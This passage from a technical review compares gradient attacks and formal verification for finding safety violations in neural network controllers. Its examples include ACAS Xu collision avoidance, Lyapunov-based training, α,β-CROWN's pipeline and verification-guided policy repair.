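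Bak and Tran round the positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the networks, which makes the number of cases finite. The analysis only has to run the networks on each rounded state, so it needs no bounds on their ReLU units. The first attempt rounded to steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5°, and divided the possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups. It usually found a path to a collision within a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed these paths on the original system, without rounding, the aircraft still came too close.

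In one of these cases, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path and would have been safe if the system had done nothing, but the system turned it back into danger. In another, the system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range or a "do not turn" command might fix this.

Bak and Tran could prove safety only under narrower conditions. With the aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the analysis checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. At 964 feet per second, a collision was possible again. The proof covers the version of the system that rounds its inputs, so it would apply to a real aircraft only if the engineers built the rounding in. It also checks for collisions only once per second, so it can miss two fast aircraft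 passing each other between checks. Bak and Tran say slightly enlarged starting sets could extend the method to continuous time.

The model assumes that sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows advice immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. These assumptions make the proof weaker but the collisions more convincing, because the system fails even in ideal conditions. An earlier study simulated 1.5 million encounters with sensor noise and realistic manoeuvres, and estimated the chance of a near mid-air collision at about 1 in 10,000. Those simulations couldn't show whether the noise or the networks caused the near collisions.

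Bak and Tran also ran random simulations under their own assumptions, in 100 batches of 1.5 million for each type of encounter.

| | Aircraft at the same altitude | Altitudes converging |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per 1.5 million random runs | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Highest speed of the advised aircraft in any collision, random runs | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Highest speed in a collision found by backward analysis | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

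Random testing would have shown that the system was unsafe when the aircraft were at the same altitude, with about one collision in 88,000 runs. When their altitudes were converging, the rate fell to about one in 21 million. An engineer who had seen only these simulations might also have wrongly thought that speeds above 500 feet per second were safe.

This kind of analysis needs a good model of the surroundings. A few numbers and simple equations are enough to model two aircraft in open sky. But a robot in an unknown room could encounter any arrangement of furniture, and a congestion controller shares its link with other senders whose behaviour nobody can specify exactly. In those settings a tester can assume that anything within the input ranges may happen, as Amir and colleagues do, or verify the policy in one particular room or network, though the result may not hold in another.

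### Comparing the harm from each method

None of these four studies ran violations found by gradient attacks and violations found by formal verification in the closed loop to compare the damage they cause. Amir and colleagues used both methods but reported physical results only for policies that the verifier rejected. Corsi and colleagues compared formal analysis with random runs, as did Bak and Tran. Zangooei and colleagues compared verifiers with one another and ran no violations in a simulator.

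Corsi and colleagues' experiment would be easy to extend. A tester could find one set of violations with PGD and another with a verifier, start the same number of simulated runs near each set, and compare the collision rates. To find out which violations matter in practice, the tester would also record ordinary runs and measure how often the policy's inputs came close to a violation in either set.

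There is no strong reason to expect the violations found by one method to be more harmful than those found by the other. An attack stops at the first input with a positive margin, and a verifier returns whichever violation its search reaches first. Neither method accounts for how likely the input is unless the tester builds that into the search. In an attack, the tester can simply start from observations recorded in ordinary runs and take small steps, so that any violation found is close to an observation the system has received. A verifier can search small ranges around the same observations and also prove that some of those ranges contain no violations.

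A gradient attack can also search whole episodes. Manganaris and colleagues call any search for an input that makes a system break its specification *falsification*, with no guarantee if the search fails. For ACAS Xu, the attack would adjust the aircraft's starting positions and speeds to reduce the smallest distance between them. As long as the sequence of advice stays the same, this distance generally changes gradually with the starting state, so the gradient is useful. When a small change in the starting state switches one piece of advice from left to right, the rest of the flight changes abruptly, and the gradient does not predict this. An attack would therefore need many starting points to cover the different sequences. The longest collision path that Bak and Tran describe lasts 159 seconds, with new advice every second.

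## What tools that combine the two methods show

Many current verifiers run an attack before they try to prove anything. A violation they report may therefore come from the attack, which is the same kind of search used as the alternative to verification in earlier comparisons.

α,β-CROWN, which won the verification competition in both 2025 and 2026, usually works this way on control problems. Li and colleagues describe three stages. The first is PGD from a large batch of starting points. If that finds no violation, the tool computes bounds once over the whole input range, which is sometimes enough for a proof. If the query is still open, branch and bound splits the range into pieces, computes bounds on each piece, and runs further attacks on the pieces. The tool returns no answer if time runs out first.

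### Why the attack comes first

The order saves time because the early stages run quickly and settle the easy queries. Suppose a tester has 100 queries, half of which contain a violation, and the stages perform as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Stage | Queries that reach it | Time per query | Queries settled | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the whole range | 100 | 1 s | 40 violations | 100 s |
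| One pass of bounds | 60 | 1 s | 20 proofs | 60 s |
| Branch and bound | 40 | 100 s | 10 violations, 30 proofs | 4,000 s |

The three stages together take 4,160 seconds, while sending every query straight to branch and bound would take 10,000 seconds at the same rate. The opening attack takes one second per query and can save a hundred, so it saves time overall if it settles more than about one query in 100. When the single pass of bounds fails to give a proof, branch and bound can still start from the limits it computed for the network's hidden units.

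PGD found 40 of this tool's 50 violations, the same 40 it found when run alone, and the later stages added the other 10. Comparing the two totals would therefore credit the verifier with 40 violations that the attack found.

Even those 10 would come from attacks. In the procedure that Li and colleagues describe, the bounds only prove pieces safe, and every violation comes from an attack on the whole range or on a piece of it. Marabou's default search, by contrast, tries to make all the ReLU pairs agree and can find a violation without following the gradient of the margin. But the violations that Zangooei and colleagues counted for α,β-CROWN may well include some that PGD found.

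### How proofs and attacks help each other

The bounds still help to find violations, because an attack can ignore any piece they have proved safe. This can matter a lot, as in the earlier example with two inputs, where an attack from the centre of the box got stuck at $p = 1$, $q = 0$, with a margin of −0.2, while the violation was at $p = 0.2$, $q = 1$.

Linear bounds over the whole box give an upper limit of about 0.30 on the margin, which is too high to prove the box safe. The usual rule for choosing a cut scores $q$ at 0.50 and $p$ at 0.10, so the verifier cuts the range of $q$ at 0.5. In the lower half, the second ReLU unit is always inactive and the margin can't exceed −0.2, which proves that half safe. This also removes the corner where the attack got stuck from the remaining search.

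In the upper half, 31.3% of random starting points lead to the violation, compared with 15.6% in the full box. This raises the probability that at least one of ten random starts succeeds from 82% to 98%. An attack that starts from the centre of the upper half still fails, because it climbs to $p = 1$, $q = 0.5$ and stops at a margin of −0.7.

Attacks can also help proofs when the tester wants the largest possible margin and not just whether it is positive. Once an attack finds a margin of 0.2, the verifier can discard any piece whose upper limit is lower than that. In the example, it discards the lower half immediately. The linear bound on the upper half is exactly 0.2, so one cut proves that the attack has found the true maximum.

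Li and colleagues describe this procedure for optimisation in general. It would suit the disagreement thresholds that Amir, Maayan and colleagues computed by running a series of yes-or-no queries in Marabou. If the procedure ran out of time, the threshold would still lie between the best value found and the highest remaining bound.

Branch and bound can find violations after a strong attack has failed, but how many it finds depends on the network. SoundnessBench is the closest thing to a direct test. Verifiers found at most a quarter of the violations hidden in its fully connected networks, while an extremely thorough attack had found none. Zhou and colleagues built those networks to defeat attacks, so ordinary policies may give quite different results.

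### Why competition scores don't separate the two searches

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports on an annual competition that compares whole tools. Seven tools competed on 25 sets of queries, including some about the ACAS Xu control networks. A violation earned the same points regardless of which stage of the tool found it.

Each tool had to support a claimed violation with the input and the network's output. Some outputs were missing or wrong, so the organisers ignored them all and reran the networks on the supplied inputs. This is a fair test of whether a violation is genuine, but it doesn't show which search found it.

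α,β-CROWN isn't the only entrant that searches before it proves. NNV, which came fifth, first simulates the network on a fixed number of samples. If none of them breaks the property, it computes the range of possible outputs, starting with a loose approximation and moving to an exact analysis where possible. Its opening search doesn't use gradients, so even a violation found in the first stage of a verifier isn't always evidence for gradient attacks.

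Solving times are only weak evidence of which method found a violation. A violation found within a second or two probably came from the opening search, but branch and bound can also be quick on an easy query.

The scoring rules make the value of the opening attack harder to see. In 2025 a tool earned no bonus for speed, so an opening attack raised its score only on queries that its later stages would have failed to finish in time. The organisers allowed up to six hours for each set, or 3.6 minutes per query for a set of 100, so trying a one-second attack first used less than 0.5% of the time per query.

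Running each tool with and without its opening attack would directly measure how much that attack contributes. To learn how many violations the tool can find without any attack, the tester would also have to switch off the attacks inside branch and bound.

### A one-step condition for long-term stability

Controller training also combines attacks and proofs. The usual aim is to show that a system settles at a target state, such as a drone hovering in place. This claim covers an unlimited number of steps, so a query with one copy of the network per step would need infinitely many copies, and twelve were already difficult for Marabou in the robot study.

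A *Lyapunov function* reduces the claim to a single step. It gives each state $x$ a number $V(x)$, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, rather like height above the bottom of a bowl. If $g(x)$ is the state one step after $x$ under the policy, the condition is

$$V(g(x)) \le (1 - \kappa)\,V(x), \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1.$$

Every step must lower the number by at least a fixed fraction $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the number falls below 1% of its starting value within 44 steps.

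The condition only has to hold in a region around the target, which Li and colleagues define as the states in a box $B$ with $V(x) < \rho$. A state in this region must also lead to another state inside the box. Since $V$ falls at every step, it stays below $\rho$, and the system can never leave the region. The query is whether any state breaks one of these rules. An attack can look for one by maximising

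$$\min\Big(\rho - V(x),\ \max\big(V(g(x)) - (1-\kappa)V(x),\ e(x)\big)\Big),$$

where $e(x)$ is positive if the next state is outside the box. A positive result is a violation.

A good policy can violate this condition. If $V$ takes the values 4, 5, 1 and 0 in successive steps, the system reaches its target even though the rise from 4 to 5 breaks the condition. The fault may lie in the choice of $V$, and a different Lyapunov function might prove the same policy stable. Violations of this condition are therefore weaker evidence of operational failure than a robot driving at a close obstacle.

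These queries can still be slow because they contain the policy, two copies of $V$ and the equations of motion. In the 2025 competition report, the α,β-CROWN team says that a new method for discarding parts of the input range cut the running time on Lyapunov queries by more than half.

### Training a controller on its own violations

*Counterexample-guided training* trains the controller and the Lyapunov function together on sampled states, then holds both fixed and searches for states that violate the Lyapunov condition. It adds these states to the training set and trains again. When the search finds no more violations, a verifier checks the whole region. If the verifier finds a violation, the algorithm adds it to the training set and resumes training.

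Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, combine three searches in this loop. The first is PGD. The second is a generative network that learns to turn random numbers into states that badly violate the condition. The third is a particle swarm, a group of candidate states that each move towards the worst violation they have found themselves and the worst the group has found. The swarm needs no gradients, so it can keep moving where the gradient has almost vanished. Gradients can easily become that small here because the networks use tanh units, whose output barely changes when the input is large.

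Hu and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems, each with three state variables. One is the Lorenz system, a set of equations known for chaotic motion, and the other is an electromagnet that holds an iron ball in the air. For both, the controller and the Lyapunov function were small networks with 80 hidden units each. They trained these networks directly on the stability condition, without reinforcement learning, but the finished controller is still a network that maps a state to an action.

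The verifier, dReal, splits the region into small pieces and computes an interval for each condition on every piece. Close to the target, $V$ and its rate of change both approach zero, so an interval that is even slightly too wide includes zero and the proof fails. Hu and colleagues therefore left out a small ball around the target and analysed it separately, using a linear approximation with bounded error. This is valid only if the ball is smaller than a radius that the analysis calculates.

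| | Lorenz system | Magnetic levitation |
|---|---|---|
| Search for violations during training | PGD | PGD and a swarm of 1,000 particles |
| dReal's result outside the ball | proved | proved |
| Radius of the ball | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Largest radius the analysis allows | 0.828 | 0.062 |

The PGD search was much better set up than the attack in the robot study. It took 60 steps of 0.04, so it could move each input by up to 2.4, more than its full range of 2. Hu and colleagues also started 30% of the runs near the edge of the excluded ball, where they expected verification to be hardest.

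The search found no violations in either final controller, and both passed verification. Hu and colleagues don't report, for either system, how many earlier versions passed the search but then failed verification. That number would show how often the search missed a violation, and it would be easy to record because the loop calls dReal only after the search finds none.

The proof is also uncertain inside the ball, because its limit on the approximation's error depends on an estimate of how sharply the system's motion curves there. Hu and colleagues sample many points and take the largest value, but the true maximum could be higher. The allowed radius is inversely proportional to the estimate, so the Lorenz result would still hold if the estimate were eight times too low, but the magnetic levitation result would fail if it were 1.6 times too low. A calculated upper limit on the curvature would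 remove this doubt.

A controller that survives attacks can still be hard to verify. Li and colleagues say that counterexample-guided training often needs a specially chosen starting point and may produce a network with loose verification bounds. They prefer *certified training*, which includes the verifier's bounds in the training loss. The algorithm divides the region into pieces and computes a lower bound on the condition for each. A piece adds nothing to the loss if its bound proves it safe, and otherwise adds the amount by which the bound falls short. If training can't eliminate this shortfall, the algorithm splits the piece.

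On a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions, certified training produced a controller that took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples. The Pong policies trained with bounds were also faster to verify than those trained with attacks. Li and colleagues still recommend adding violations to the training loss as a further check. Attacks also work better in this setting because each one searches only a small piece.

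### Repairing a policy that fails verification

Retraining on violations can introduce new faults elsewhere, since any change to a network's weights may affect its output on every input. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) avoid this by changing the policy only where verification fails. Their policies round each observation to one of a finite number of cells, each with a fixed action. A repair replaces the action in some cells and leaves the rest unchanged.

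The hard part is finding which action to replace. Suppose a car is closing on the vehicle ahead at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10 metres to match the other vehicle's speed. If the gap is 9 metres, every action leads to a crash, so the mistake happened earlier.

ReachECO computes which states the system can reach, one step at a time. When some of these states could lead to a crash, it looks for different actions that would avoid it. If it finds none, it goes back a step and tries again. After a repair, it recomputes the reachable states, because a new action may lead to new states. Verification can stop once the next set of states lies entirely inside the previous one, which proves that the policy is safe forever.

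Kresse and colleagues tested the tool on five cruise-control policies that follow a vehicle moving at constant speed, and compared it with several ways of retraining. Some methods received the full set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, and others only the crash states.

| Method | Unavoidable crashes known in advance | Proved safe | Time | Share of the policy changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
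| ReachECO | yes | yes | 2 s | 8% |
| Retraining on failures found by BBReach | yes | yes | 25 s | 97% |
| Retraining on failures found by NCubeV | yes | yes | 1,760 s | 48% |
| ReachECO | no | yes | 19 s | 13% |
| Retraining with STLGym | no | no | 47 s | 41% |

BBReach and NCubeV are verifiers, so retraining on the failures they find is a form of counterexample-guided training. This retraining worked, but it changed far more of the policy than the repairs did. NCubeV's policies were ordinary ReLU networks, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with the others. STLGym continued the reinforcement learning for another 200,000 steps without a verifier. None of its policies was completely safe even in test runs, and some earned much less reward than before. The average reward of the repaired policies rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

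In a second task, steering a simulated car, Kresse and colleagues ran the original policy 1,000 times and saw no unsafe behaviour, which puts its failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Verification still found a possible failure after three steps. ReachECO repaired the policy in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells.

We can't tell from this whether testing had missed a real failure. The test runs almost never visited several of the repaired regions, so the original policy may have crashed there on rare occasions, or the reported failure may be a false alarm caused by loose bounds. Kresse and colleagues leave both possibilities open. The test runs were also random samples, so we can learn little from this case about what a directed attack would have missed.

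A directed attack could help settle whether the original policy can crash by searching for a starting state from which it does. An ordinary gradient attack wouldn't work, because the action is constant within each cell and so its gradient is zero. The search would have to use gradients of the car's motion while the sequence of actions stays the same, or a gradient-free method such as particle swarm optimization.

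### Proving first and searching afterwards

α,β-CROWN attacks first, but the opposite order can be better when a system has many possible sequences of decisions. Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025), in *RampoNN*, study ordinary control programs in which each step follows one of several branches. One of their examples is a program that opens and closes the valves of a water tank. It has four branches, so ten steps allow about a million sequences.

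RampoNN first works out the range of commands that each branch can issue, then uses a neural network model of the physical system to bound how close each group of sequences can come to breaking the safety rule. If the bounds prove that the first few decisions always lead to safe behaviour, the tool discards every sequence that begins with them. A search program, S-TaLiRo, then looks for actual failures among the sequences that the bounds leave undecided.

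Tsujio and colleagues report that this speeds up the search for failures by up to 98.27%. If that figure is the reduction in search time, the search is about 58 times as fast in the best case. S-TaLiRo uses random optimisation methods, not gradients, and can miss failures, so RampoNN as a whole is incomplete, even though the bounds discard only sequences proved safe. The proofs also depend on a known limit on the physical model's error.

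The speed-up depends heavily on tight bounds. Tsujio and colleagues compared the computed range of outputs with the range they saw in about 10 million random samples. The computed range was about four times as large for a ReLU model of the water tank with three layers of 128 units, and about 70 times as large for one with four layers of 512 units. They replaced the ReLU units with polynomial ones, for which they could compute much tighter bounds.

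The method doesn't require a hand-written program. A policy that picks from a list of actions also produces a tree of action sequences, 59,049 of them for the navigation robot over ten moves. Bounds could rule out the sequences that can't end in a collision, and a gradient attack could search each of the others separately. As with ACAS Xu, the gradient is useful within a single sequence. If the bounds were loose, however, the attack would still have to search nearly all of the sequences.
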